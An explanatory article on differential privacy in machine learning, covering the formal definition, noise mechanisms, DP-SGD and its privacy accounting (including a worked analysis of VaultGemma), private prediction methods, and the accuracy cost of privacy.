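# Differential Privacy and Provable Safety Guarantees for Machine Learning

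## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of privacy for computations on people's records. It limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one record. Each possible result must be about as likely with a given person's data as without it. The definition applies to both tables of census counts and neural networks. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used differential privacy successfully. In machine learning, the result is the trained model, so the guarantee limits how much a single training record can influence it.

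### How a model comes to give away its training data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by gradient descent. They feed it a small batch of examples, measure its error on them, and calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect that error. The list of these effects is the gradient. They then shift all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat with new batches many thousands of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the error measures how poorly the model predicted each next word.

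Nothing in this loop separates general knowledge from particular facts. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, an online tutorial, contrasts a pattern worth learning (patients who smoke are more likely to have heart disease) with a fact about one patient (Jane Smith has heart disease). Learning either one lowers the training error. A phone number that occurs in a single document is an extreme case because no general rule predicts its digits, so the model can do well on them only by storing them. Researchers call it memorisation when a model reproduces its training text word for word, or nearly so.

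In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a record tries to learn whether it was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on their training examples than on new ones, and the attacker exploits that gap. The answer alone can be damaging, since learning that someone is in a cancer clinic's files all but reveals a diagnosis. Membership inference can also help attackers reconstruct training data, and the tutorial describes attackers who repeatedly guess at possible examples until one produces a strong membership signal. Good performance on new data does not rule out these attacks, because accuracy is averaged over many people and privacy must also protect the unusual ones.

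Older remedies for this sort of leak have often failed. Dwork and Roth (2014), in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how researchers identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset without names by matching it against public voter rolls. Others identified Netflix subscribers in the same way, using public film ratings. Publishing only totals does not help much either. Someone who learns how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it, can subtract one total from the other to find out whether Mr X has it.

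### The definition

Differential privacy compares what an observer can learn about a person when that person's record is included in the data with what the observer can learn when it is left out. It does not compare what the observer knew before and after the analysis, because, as Dwork and Roth explain, no useful computation can guarantee that nobody learns anything about a person. Suppose a study finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes now knows more about his health and may charge him higher premiums. But the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion if the man had never joined the study, so the harm comes from the study's finding rather than from the use of his record.

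Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, gave this comparison its mathematical form, under the name "ε-indistinguishability". (Dwork and Roth credit the present name to Michael Schroeder.) The 2006 version had a single parameter, ε. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) credits the version with a second parameter, δ, to that paper together with another from the same year. In this now standard form, a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

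Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

The mechanism M is the whole randomised procedure that the guarantee covers, such as a survey, a published table or a complete training run. Pr is the probability over M's random choices, with the data held fixed, so the guarantee requires no assumption about where the data came from. S can be any set of outcomes, for instance all the models that complete a certain sentence with Jane Smith's address. The number e is about 2.718. Because the inequality must hold for every pair, it also holds with x and y swapped, so a record can neither raise nor lower the probability of an outcome by much.

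Neighbouring datasets differ in exactly one privacy unit. This definition leaves two choices open, one of which is what "differ" means. Some papers add or remove a unit, while others replace one unit with another. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* uses the add-or-remove convention and notes that a replacement then counts as two changes. When δ = 0, a mechanism with ε = 1 under add-or-remove is therefore guaranteed only ε = 2 under replacement, so readers need to know which convention each paper uses before comparing their values of ε.

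The other choice, the privacy unit, defines what counts as one record and usually matters more. Dwork and Roth give the example of a film recommender, whose designers can protect either single ratings or each person's entire history. Protecting single ratings hides whether a person watched a particular film, but not a general taste for westerns. For a language model, the unit may be a text sequence, a document or everything one person wrote. Protecting all of a person's data gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to do.

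The main parameter, ε, caps the ratio between the two probabilities at e^ε, so smaller values mean more privacy. The probabilities may differ by about 11% at ε = 0.1 and by a factor of 7.4 at ε = 2.

The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure, and how small it must be depends on the number of records, n. A data holder who picks one record at random and publishes it in full exposes someone every time. But changing one record changes the distribution of outputs by only 1/n, so this scheme satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The 2006 paper used this scheme to argue that a definition of privacy must limit the worst-case ratio between probabilities, because the average difference can be tiny even when every output exposes someone. Dwork and Roth therefore call values of δ around 1/n very dangerous. *On the ‘Semantics’ of Differential Privacy* (2008) derives a more exact threshold,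 showing that the guarantee remains meaningful when δ is below roughly ε²/n. For a million records and ε = 0.5, that is 0.00000025.

### Coins and noise

Randomised response is the simplest mechanism that meets the definition. Social scientists devised it for asking embarrassing questions. The interviewer asks whether the respondent has done something illegal, and the respondent secretly flips a coin. She tells the truth if it lands tails, but if it lands heads she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

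Someone who did it says "yes" with probability 3/4: 1/2 from answering truthfully and 1/4 from the second coin. Someone who did not do it says "yes" with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore 3 times as likely from someone who did it, and a "no" is 3 times as likely from someone who did not. Setting e^ε = 3 gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, so the survey is differentially private with that ε and δ = 0. The privacy unit is one person's answer.

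The researcher can still estimate the share of offenders. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so she doubles the observed share and subtracts one half. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are offenders, about 300 will say "yes" (75 of the offenders and 225 of the others), and 2 × 0.30 − 0.5 gives 10%. The coin flips typically put the estimate off by about 2.7 percentage points in a survey of this size, and by about a tenth of that with 100,000 respondents, while each person's answer stays deniable.

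A useful procedure must use randomness to be differentially private. Dwork and Roth sketch why. If a deterministic procedure is useful, it gives different outputs on some two datasets. If one dataset is changed into the other a row at a time, the output must change at some step. An observer who knows every row except the one changed at that step can then work out that row from the output.

In most applications, a trusted party holds the true data, computes the answer and adds random noise to it, instead of asking each person to flip coins. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the computation, meaning the most that its answer can change between neighbouring datasets. A count has sensitivity 1, because one person can change it by at most 1, however large the database. Matching the noise to the sensitivity was the central idea of the 2006 paper, which used a Laplace distribution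 with a scale of sensitivity divided by ε. This distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially. Dwork and Roth show that the resulting error can be small. If the US census published how often each of 10,000 first names occurs, with ε = 1, there would be a 95% probability that the noise changed no count by more than about 12, in a country of over 300 million.

Training uses a different kind of noise. The Gaussian mechanism computes a list of numbers and adds to each one an independent draw from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A standard result for ε below 1 is that a standard deviation of

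σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Here Δ is the sensitivity as ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the summed squares of all the changes that one unit can cause. For a single count with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.7.

The Gaussian mechanism needs δ because changing one person's data can shift the centre of the bell curve from which the output is drawn. Near the middle, the original and shifted curves have similar heights, but the ratio between them grows without limit in the tails, so no finite ε covers every output. δ allows for the rare outputs that ε does not cover. The advantage of Gaussian noise is that it grows much more slowly with the length of a list. If one person can shift each of a million numbers by 1, the Laplace mechanism must scale its noise to the sum of the shifts, which is a million, while the Gaussian mechanism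 scales its noise to the straight-line distance, which is a thousand. A gradient is such a list, with one entry per parameter, and DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, adds Gaussian noise to gradients at every step.

### What ε means to an attacker

The strongest attacker the definition allows for knows every record except one and wants to decide whether Jane Smith's record was in the data. Before seeing the model, he has some degree of suspicion that it was. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains the guarantee as a limit on how much seeing the output can change that suspicion.

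Bayes' rule gives the exact limit. It multiplies his starting odds that Jane's record was used by the ratio of this output's probability with her record to its probability without it. When δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε, so his odds can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the resulting cap on his certainty for any starting odds. If he starts at even odds, his certainty that the record was used can reach at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

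| ε | Most that the odds can multiply by | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

The guarantee alone gives Jane meaningful protection at ε = 1, but at ε = 8 it allows an attacker who thought she was unlikely to be in the data to become nearly certain that she is. Practitioners do report values that large, for which the theorem alone offers little reassurance.

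How far an attacker's belief can move depends on where it starts. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) finds that the largest possible increase occurs when the initial belief is 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 2, this means a rise from 27% to as much as 73%. When δ is above 0, such limits hold only with a certain probability. For ε = 1.8 and δ = 0.00001, the paper gives bounds that hold at least 95% of the time. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) derived some of the missing limits on how far an attacker's belief can move when δ is above 0 and neighbours differ by replacement.

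The odds may also be the easiest way to explain ε to potential participants. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) suggests telling them how many times higher the odds of compromise become if they take part. This factor is three for randomised response with two fair coins.

All these figures are upper bounds that hold even for the worst output, the worst pair of datasets and an attacker who knows everything else. Dwork and Roth stress that failing to meet a given ε may mean anything from a meaningless technicality to the exposure of the entire database. A large ε is therefore weak evidence that a model does not leak, rather than evidence that it does.

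### Consequences of the definition

Three properties follow directly from the inequality, and most of the practical use of differential privacy depends on them.

Further processing cannot weaken the guarantee. If someone applies a function f to the output of a private mechanism, any event concerning f's result corresponds to a set of original outputs, and the inequality already covers every such set. So once a model's parameters are private, so is every text the model generates, every compressed copy of it and every later version developed without going back to the protected records. The limit on what Jane's record adds to an attacker's knowledge holds however much computing power or outside information he has, even if he combines the model with leaked databases that do not exist yet.

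Privacy losses compose, meaning that when several private mechanisms use the same data, their epsilons add up and so do their deltas. The total loss has to grow with repeated queries because an analyst could ask for the same noisy count a thousand times and average out the noise. In 2006, Dwork and colleagues already described a "privacy budget" that successive queries use up. Plain addition is safe but pessimistic, and over the thousands of steps of a training run it would produce an absurdly large ε. Private training of neural networks therefore depends on tighter composition rules.

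Differential privacy gives groups a weaker guarantee. If k units change at once, ε becomes kε and δ becomes δ(e^{kε} − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) states as a lemma. The formula follows from changing the units one at a time. Each change multiplies the bound on the probability by e^ε and then adds δ. Later changes also multiply the δ terms already added, so after k changes these terms total δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^{(k−1)ε}), a geometric series that sums to the formula above.

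If a guarantee sets ε = 2 per document, ε is 8 for a person who wrote four of the documents. An attacker who starts from even odds can then reach at most 99.97% confidence, up from 88%, and δ grows by a factor of about 466. Dwork and Roth give a looser formula for δ that would put the factor above 1,600. Even the tighter formula gives only an upper limit, and *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that no single pair of ε and δ can, in general, describe a group's protection exactly. Dwork and Roth also note that the savings from tighter composition rules do not carry over to groups.

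### What lies outside the promise

Differential privacy does not keep facts about a population secret, nor should it. If a differentially private model learns that a certain symptom usually means a certain disease, anyone can apply that to Jane, who may feel that the model has revealed something about her. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the right comparison, which is between what people can infer about her from the release and what they could have inferred if the data holder had first removed her information. If the two match, the guarantee holds, even if the inference is uncomfortable.

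Differential privacy gives little protection to facts that appear in many records. If a family secret appears in fifty e-mails by different people, and each e-mail is protected at ε = 2, the guarantee for all fifty together is only ε = 100. Web text often repeats the same information, so this limit matters a lot for language models, and experiments on memorisation are directly relevant. Part of the problem is that people think of a secret as belonging to the person it concerns, whereas the theorem protects whatever unit the designers chose. Even if that unit is everything one author wrote, a document may describe someone other than its author.

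Differential privacy protects only the data it is applied to. If developers train a model on public web pages in the ordinary way and then refine it privately on hospital notes, the guarantee covers the notes but not the web pages or what a user types into the finished system. Dwork and Roth make the general point that differential privacy does not create privacy where none previously existed.

### Four questions to ask of any provable guarantee

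NIST gives the example of a software vendor who claims that its product will prevent anyone from ever re-identifying a person in the database. A buyer who hears the word "proof" may accept such a claim without question. Anyone assessing a provable guarantee, whether of privacy or of an AI system's safety, needs to know which property the proof establishes, under what assumptions, how tight the bound is, and whether the running code matches the proof.

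Differential privacy often promises less than the word "private" suggests. It means that removing one unit of data barely changes the probability of any output, so a buyer should ask what counts as a unit. A guarantee for single text sequences can have the same ε as a guarantee for whole people but give much weaker protection to somebody who wrote ten thousand sequences.

Differential privacy requires unusually few assumptions, which is a large part of its appeal. The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows, how much computing power the attacker has, or how the data arose. It does require properly generated randomness, and the version with added noise also requires a trustworthy party to hold the raw records. Proofs about other properties tend to need more assumptions. For example, a proof that a robot will not hit anyone depends on a description of the robot's surroundings,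 which may be wrong.

A proven bound is useful only if it is tight enough. Dwork and Roth show that taking part in a private dataset can raise the probability of any harm by at most a factor of e^ε. If someone already faced a 1% chance of harm, ε = 0.1 limits it to about 1.1%. At ε = 8 the limit is 2,981%, which is called a vacuous bound because it rules out nothing. A system with a vacuous bound may still work well, but the theorem gives no reason to trust it, so other evidence is needed.

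The last question is whether the software implements the mechanism correctly, which a proof about the mechanism cannot establish. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), NIST's advice to practitioners, includes a discussion of "privacy hazards", the pitfalls that appear when people turn the mathematics into working systems. Dwork and Roth describe one such pitfall. The proofs treat noise as a real number of unlimited precision, but computers round, so the program differs from the mechanism in the proof. Some outputs that are possible on one dataset become impossible on its neighbour, and an attacker who sees such an output knows for certain which of the two datasets produced it. Ilya Mironov discovered this flaw and proposed a repair.

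## How training with noise is proved private

A count is easy to protect because one person can change it by at most 1. Nobody knows a useful limit on how much one person's record can change the parameters of a trained neural network, because an unusual record can shift the first update, which changes every gradient after it. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, point out that noise added to the finished parameters would have to allow for the worst case, and that so much noise would ruin the model. They instead add noise during training, when each record's influence on each update is easy to limit. Their method is called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, still call it the standard algorithm.

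### One step of DP-SGD

Before training, the developers choose a sampling rate q, a clipping limit C, a noise multiplier σ and a number of steps T. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random batch by including each of the N training examples independently with probability q.
2. It computes the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
3. It measures the straight-line length of each gradient and scales any gradient longer than C down to length C.
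4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds to each entry of the sum an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. It divides the result by qN, the expected batch size, and uses it to update the parameters.

In symbols, with gᵢ for the gradient of example i, the update uses

g̃ = (1/qN) · ( Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ).

Clipping each example's gradient to a length of at most C bounds the sensitivity, because one example can then move the sum by at most C. Without clipping, a single garbled example could have a gradient thousands of times longer than the rest, and no fixed amount of noise could hide it. Developers of ordinary models often clip too, but they usually clip the average gradient of the whole batch. That would not help here, since one enormous gradient could still determine the direction of the average.

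Clipping each example separately takes extra computing time. In *JAX-Privacy*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown for their software library on one consumer graphics card. With transformers, the type of network behind language models, private training processed 62% to 75% as many examples per second as ordinary training.

A low clipping limit C distorts the average gradient, while a high one requires more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

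The last step divides by the expected batch size, as *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) specifies. The actual size depends on whether the program drew Jane Smith's record, so dividing by it would allow her record to rescale everyone else's contribution, and C would no longer limit her influence.

### Why the proof covers any network

The starting parameters do not depend on the data. If Jane's example is in the first batch, the noisy sum follows a bell curve whose centre is at most C away from where it would be without it. This is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C, so the first noisy gradient is private.

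The parameters at the second step depend on the data only through the first noisy gradient. An attacker who has seen that gradient can work out the new parameters himself. Given those parameters, Jane's example can again move the sum by at most C. The same argument works at every later step. Privacy researchers call this adaptive composition. Each computation may depend on the earlier results, and the privacy losses still add up in the usual way.

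The argument uses no facts about the network. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) states it for any procedure that turns each example into a vector of limited length, using a rule that may change at every step in response to earlier noisy results. A clipped gradient is one such vector. The guarantee therefore holds for a network of any depth, whether or not it learns anything, and even if an attacker wrote all the other training records. The final parameters are a function of the noisy gradients, so the guarantee extends to them by post-processing, and developers can replace plain gradient descent with another update rule without redoing the proof. They must still ensure that each vector depends only on its own example and on earlier noisy results. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each example using the others in its batch, breaks this condition.

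The proof assumes the attacker sees every noisy gradient, although a real attacker usually sees only the finished model. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Annamalai that hiding the intermediate steps does not improve the guarantee without further assumptions about the error function.

### Why random batches help

Suppose one noisy step would be (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private if Jane's example were certain to be in the batch. With sampling, it is there only with probability q. Take any set of outcomes and call its probability p when her example is absent from the dataset. When her example is present, the probability is at most

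(1 − q)·p + q·(e^ε₀·p + δ₀) = (1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1))·p + qδ₀.

Sampling reduces ε₀ to ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ₀ to qδ₀, an effect researchers call privacy amplification by subsampling. With ε₀ = 1 and a sampling rate q of 1%, ε for the step falls to about 0.017.

The saving depends on the attacker not knowing which steps used Jane's example, and on the sampling being random as the proof describes, which is often untrue of real training code. Feldman and colleagues add that the batch sizes must stay secret, since an extra example in a batch is a clue that Jane's was used. This requirement is usually easy to meet when one company trains a model in its own data centre. In federated training, however, people's phones compute the gradients and send them to a server, which can count the messages. Feldman and colleagues propose adding a random number of dummy messages that contribute nothing to the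 sum. In their tests, this raised the privacy loss by less than 1% once the expected number of dummies matched the standard deviation of the batch size.

### Adding up the losses

Abadi and colleagues worked through an example with 10,000 steps, a 1% sampling rate, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Adding up the ε of each step gives about 220. The strong composition theorem, then the best general rule, gives 9.34. Their method, the moments accountant, gives 1.26. The noise and the model are the same in all three cases, and only the calculation differs. A better calculation also lets developers reach a target ε with less noise.

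Simple addition overestimates the total privacy loss because it assumes that every step leaks as much as it can. The privacy loss of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability with Jane's record to its probability without it. Because of the noise, some outputs make her presence look more likely and others less likely, so the losses partly cancel over many steps. Abadi and colleagues proved that the noise needed for a given ε grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

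The moments accountant tracks averages of e^(λ × privacy loss) for a range of values of λ. It adds up the logarithms of these averages over the training steps, then uses a standard inequality to convert the totals into ε and δ. The conversion makes the proven guarantee slightly weaker than the true one. Newer accountants avoid most of this gap by tracking the privacy loss distribution, which gives the probability of every possible loss.

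The calculation starts with the worst case for one step. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so only its component along Jane's gradient can hide her, and the problem reduces to a single number z. Measured in units of C, z follows N(0, σ²) without her example and the mixture (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²) with it. The loss at z is therefore

ln(1 − q + q·e^((2z − 1)/(2σ²))).

The total privacy loss L after T steps is the sum of T independent draws from the distribution of the one-step loss. A computer can calculate the distribution of L with high accuracy. For any ε, the matching δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)). The accountant repeats the calculation with the two datasets swapped and keeps the larger δ. Each training run therefore has a curve of valid (ε, δ) pairs, with δ shrinking as ε grows, and developers publish one point on it.

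### VaultGemma's numbers

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start. The paper gives most of the settings needed to follow the calculation.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100,000 | published |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences | published |
| Sequence length | 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) | published |
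| Noise multiplier | 0.614 | published |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | published |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens | published |
| Number of sequences | about 12.7 billion | estimate |
| Sampling rate | about 4 × 10⁻⁵ | estimate |
| Noise per entry of the averaged gradient | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of C | calculated |

The estimated sampling rate is the batch size divided by the number of sequences, assuming the 13 trillion tokens fill the sequences exactly. At that rate, training used each sequence about four times. Developers often set δ near one over the number of records. If Google did so, there were closer to 9 billion sequences, and the rate was nearer 6 × 10⁻⁵.

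The noise per entry is tiny, but so is the most that one sequence can contribute to the averaged gradient, which is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ times C. Along the direction of that sequence's gradient, the noise is about 0.61 times that maximum. Across a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 4% of C. Large batches make training with this much noise workable, because dividing by half a million shrinks the noise but preserves what the sequences have in common. Sinha and colleagues used short sequences partly so that they could use such large batches.

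This amount of noise would give very little protection without sampling. Chua and colleagues quote the exact formula for a single unsampled step,

δ = Φ(1/(2σ) − σε) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − σε),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For σ = 0.614 and ε = 2, δ comes to about 0.19, which is 1.7 billion times the published limit. If δ stays at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead, ε is about 11. Either way, one step would exceed the budget for the entire run. Sampling alone does not rescue simple addition, either: at the estimated rate, each step would cost about 1.7, for a total ε of roughly 170,000.

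The distribution of losses explains how the total can be 2. The loss in a typical step is about 0.0001 or less in size, and these losses largely cancel, so their sum after 100,000 steps is usually within about 0.05 of zero. For one step to produce a loss of 2, the batch must include Jane's sequence and the noise must land about 6.5 standard deviations out in the direction of her gradient. At the estimated sampling rate, the chance of this happening at any point in the run is about 10⁻¹⁰, close to the published δ. This rough check suggests that the reported ε describes a very rare event and the typical loss is far smaller.

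A δ this close to one over the number of sequences deserves some suspicion, because a method that published one random record in full could also satisfy the definition. DP-SGD does not do this, and the same run also satisfies much smaller values of δ at somewhat larger values of ε.

The guarantee uses "zeroing-out" adjacency, in which neighbouring datasets have the same number of sequences, but one has an empty placeholder with a zero gradient where the other has a real sequence. If neighbours instead differ by replacing one real sequence with another, the published figure implies a guarantee of only ε = 4.

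Google also had to handle batches of varying size, because its chips work best with batches of a fixed size. Truncated Poisson sampling adds dummy examples to small batches and drops random examples from batches that are too big. The dummy examples are harmless, but dropping examples complicates the proof, because Jane's example can push somebody else's out of a full batch and so move the sum by as much as 2C. Chua and colleagues handle this by making overflow extremely unlikely and adding T(1 + e^ε) times its probability per step to δ. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, counts the doubled sensitivity only when a batch overflows, so developers can set the maximum batch size closer to the expected size and waste less computing.

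VaultGemma was trained on 2,048 chips, each handling four sequences at a time and making 64 passes per update. This suggests a maximum batch size of 524,288 sequences, almost nine standard deviations above the expected size. By the formula from Chua and colleagues, truncating larger batches to that maximum would add only about 1% to δ.

The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, which Google made by sampling and packing documents. One sequence can contain several short documents, and a long document can extend over many sequences. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate units. For text that appears in seven sequences, group privacy gives ε = 14, which corresponds to a factor (e^ε) of more than a million. The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because Google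 built it without differential privacy.

### Noise that partly cancels itself

Some developers cannot sample at random. In federated training, for instance, the developer may have to accept whichever phones are available. Feldman and colleagues say that federated projects have adopted methods that don't rely on sampling because it is hard to carry out and keep secret. McKenna and colleagues name DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) and matrix factorisation as two methods that use correlated noise.

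These methods make the noise at later steps cancel some of the earlier noise. In plain gradient descent, the parameters depend on the running sum of all gradients so far, and independent noise at each step keeps accumulating in that sum. Cancelling some of the noise keeps the sum more accurate.

DP-FTRL can do this with a tree of partial sums. In a run of 1,024 steps that uses each example once, the program adds up the gradients in blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 steps, and adds noise once to each block's total. Each example falls into 11 blocks, so the noise on each total must be √11 times as large as for a single step. But any running sum needs at most 10 blocks, so its noise is at most √110, or about 10.5, times the single-step noise. With independent noise at each step, the noise in the final sum would be √1,024, or 32, times the single-step noise.

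Matrix factorisation generalises the idea by writing the running sums as a matrix A multiplied by the list of gradients, then splitting A into a product BD. The method multiplies the gradients by D, adds noise, and multiplies the result by B. The sensitivity depends on D and the error in the final result depends on B, so a computer can search for the split that leaves the least noise in the result.

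The proof treats the whole run as one use of the Gaussian mechanism. It doesn't need random batches, but it needs a limit on how often each person's data can appear, and the program must keep track of earlier noise. DP-SGD remains attractive when a developer holds all the data and can sample it properly, as Google did for VaultGemma. Developers can also combine the two approaches. Ganesh describes a banded form of matrix factorisation that generalises DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, and his analysis of truncated batches also applies to this form.

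### Protecting the answers instead of the parameters

DP-SGD protects people even if the developer publishes every parameter. Many models, though, run on a company's servers, and users see only the answers. Private prediction leaves the model unprotected and adds randomness to each answer. Every answer uses up some of the privacy budget, whereas a privately trained model can answer any number of questions without further privacy loss.

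PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) is the best-known example. Developers split the private data into separate parts and train one "teacher" model on each. To label a new example, the teachers vote, and the program adds noise to the vote counts and releases the winner. Jane's record can affect only one teacher. If that teacher switches its vote, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/γ makes each label private with ε = 2γ. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), the original PATE paper, gives a total for T labels of

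ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ)).

With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to about 5.8 for 100 labels and 25 for 1,000. PATE caps the privacy loss by using a limited number of labels to train a "student" model on public data. The student can then answer any number of questions without adding to the loss. PATE suits classification tasks where plenty of unlabelled public data exist and the teachers mostly agree, since under a more refined analysis, votes with a clear winner add less to the privacy loss. It also works with any kind of model, although training all the teachers can take a lot of computation.

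Private prediction has often given worse results than private training. In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) attribute this largely to adding enough noise for the worst possible dataset, even when changing a few records in the real one would hardly affect the prediction. They calculate how far each prediction could move if someone added or removed a few records, which reduced the noise by up to a factor of ten in their tests.

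Generating text is harder because each new token is another release. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) generates text based on a set of sensitive documents, such as medical notes. For each new token, the language model scores every possible token once per document, with that document in its prompt, and once more with no document. The program clips the difference each document makes to the scores, averages the clipped differences, and adds the average to the scores obtained without a document. It then picks the next token at random according to the new scores, and this random choice provides the privacy.

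Clipping only the differences avoids using privacy budget on grammar and general knowledge that the model already has without the documents. On medical notes, the differences had about a tenth of the spread of the full scores. The clipping limit could therefore be about 1 instead of 8, and each token needed about an eighth as many documents and model calls. Vinod and colleagues report good long texts with less than four to eight times the computation of ordinary generation, compared with 100 times or more for the earlier method. They favour this approach when private fine-tuning of a large model would cost too much. It also suits documents that arrive only when the system is already in use.

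*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) replaces differential privacy with a different definition, PAC privacy. PAC privacy assumes that the secret was drawn at random from a known set of possibilities, and it limits the mutual information between the secret and the output, which measures how much the output reveals about the secret on average. Differential privacy instead covers every pair of neighbouring datasets.

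The system divides the private text into 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly half of them, and adapts a public language model to each subset. It picks one subset at random to be the secret. The adapted models vote on every token, and the system adds noise according to how much they disagree, with none when they are unanimous. In a test with the small language model GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, the system kept at least 74% of the benefit of training on the private data. The proof shows that after a million tokens, an attacker guessing whether a record was in the secret subset can be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

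That figure is not comparable to VaultGemma's ε = 2, though it sounds much better than the 88% certainty that ε = 2 allows, at most, from even odds. The same mutual-information limit would permit a system that revealed the secret subset outright about once in 20,000 runs. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also planted a test phrase and made the models memorise it. At a setting where attackers could not measurably improve their guesses about whether the phrase was in the secret subset, the system still produced the phrase at essentially the same rate.

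## Why privacy must cost accuracy

DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise to them, so a privately trained model usually fits its data less well. Better methods can reduce this loss but cannot always remove it. Researchers have proved lower bounds, which are theorems that establish the minimum error any differentially private algorithm must make on certain problems.

### The price in convex learning

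Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, worked out the price for convex problems. A convex error function has the shape of a bowl, with no false bottoms for gradient descent to get stuck in. Linear regression and support vector machines have error functions of this kind, but deep networks do not. The program must choose d parameters from a bounded region to minimise the average error on n records. The theorem assumes a limit on how fast any record's error can change as the parameters move. If the units make both this limit and the width of the region equal to 1, the best and worst parameters differ in average error by at most 1. In these units, the best (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm has an extra error of about

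√d / (εn)

on the hardest datasets, up to logarithmic factors and never more than 1.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each record is an arrow of length 1 in d dimensions, and the program must find the arrows' average direction. Replacing one record moves the average by at most 2/n, so the Gaussian mechanism adds noise of roughly 1/(εn) in each dimension, with a total length of about √d/(εn). This noise hides the direction of the average arrow if the arrow is no longer than the noise, but has far less effect if the arrow is much longer. Bassily and colleagues used linear problems like this one to prove that no private algorithm can avoid this loss of accuracy.

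With δ = 0, the price rises to d/(εn), which is a thousand times higher for a million parameters.

| Data and model | n | d | √d/(εn) at ε = 2 | With logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, linear classifier | 50,000 | 30,720 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| Small images, small network | 50,000 | 1 million | 0.01 | 3.6 (vacuous) |
| Web text, language model | 10 billion | 1 billion | 0.0000016 | 0.003 |

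The last column includes the logarithmic factors from the proven guarantee for noisy gradient descent, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for the images and 10⁻¹¹ for the web text. Both columns set the unknown constant factors to 1, so the values are only rough. For the small network, the guarantee is vacuous because the error cannot exceed 1. The web-scale model has a thousand times as many parameters as the small network, but its worst-case loss of accuracy is far lower because it has 200,000 times as many records.

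Learning from a finite sample of n examples causes error even without privacy. For generalised linear models, a family of convex problems that includes logistic regression, this error is about 1/√n in the worst case. Privacy adds less error than this when the number of parameters, d, is below ε²n. At ε = 2, that limit is 200,000 parameters for the image dataset and 40 billion for the web corpus.

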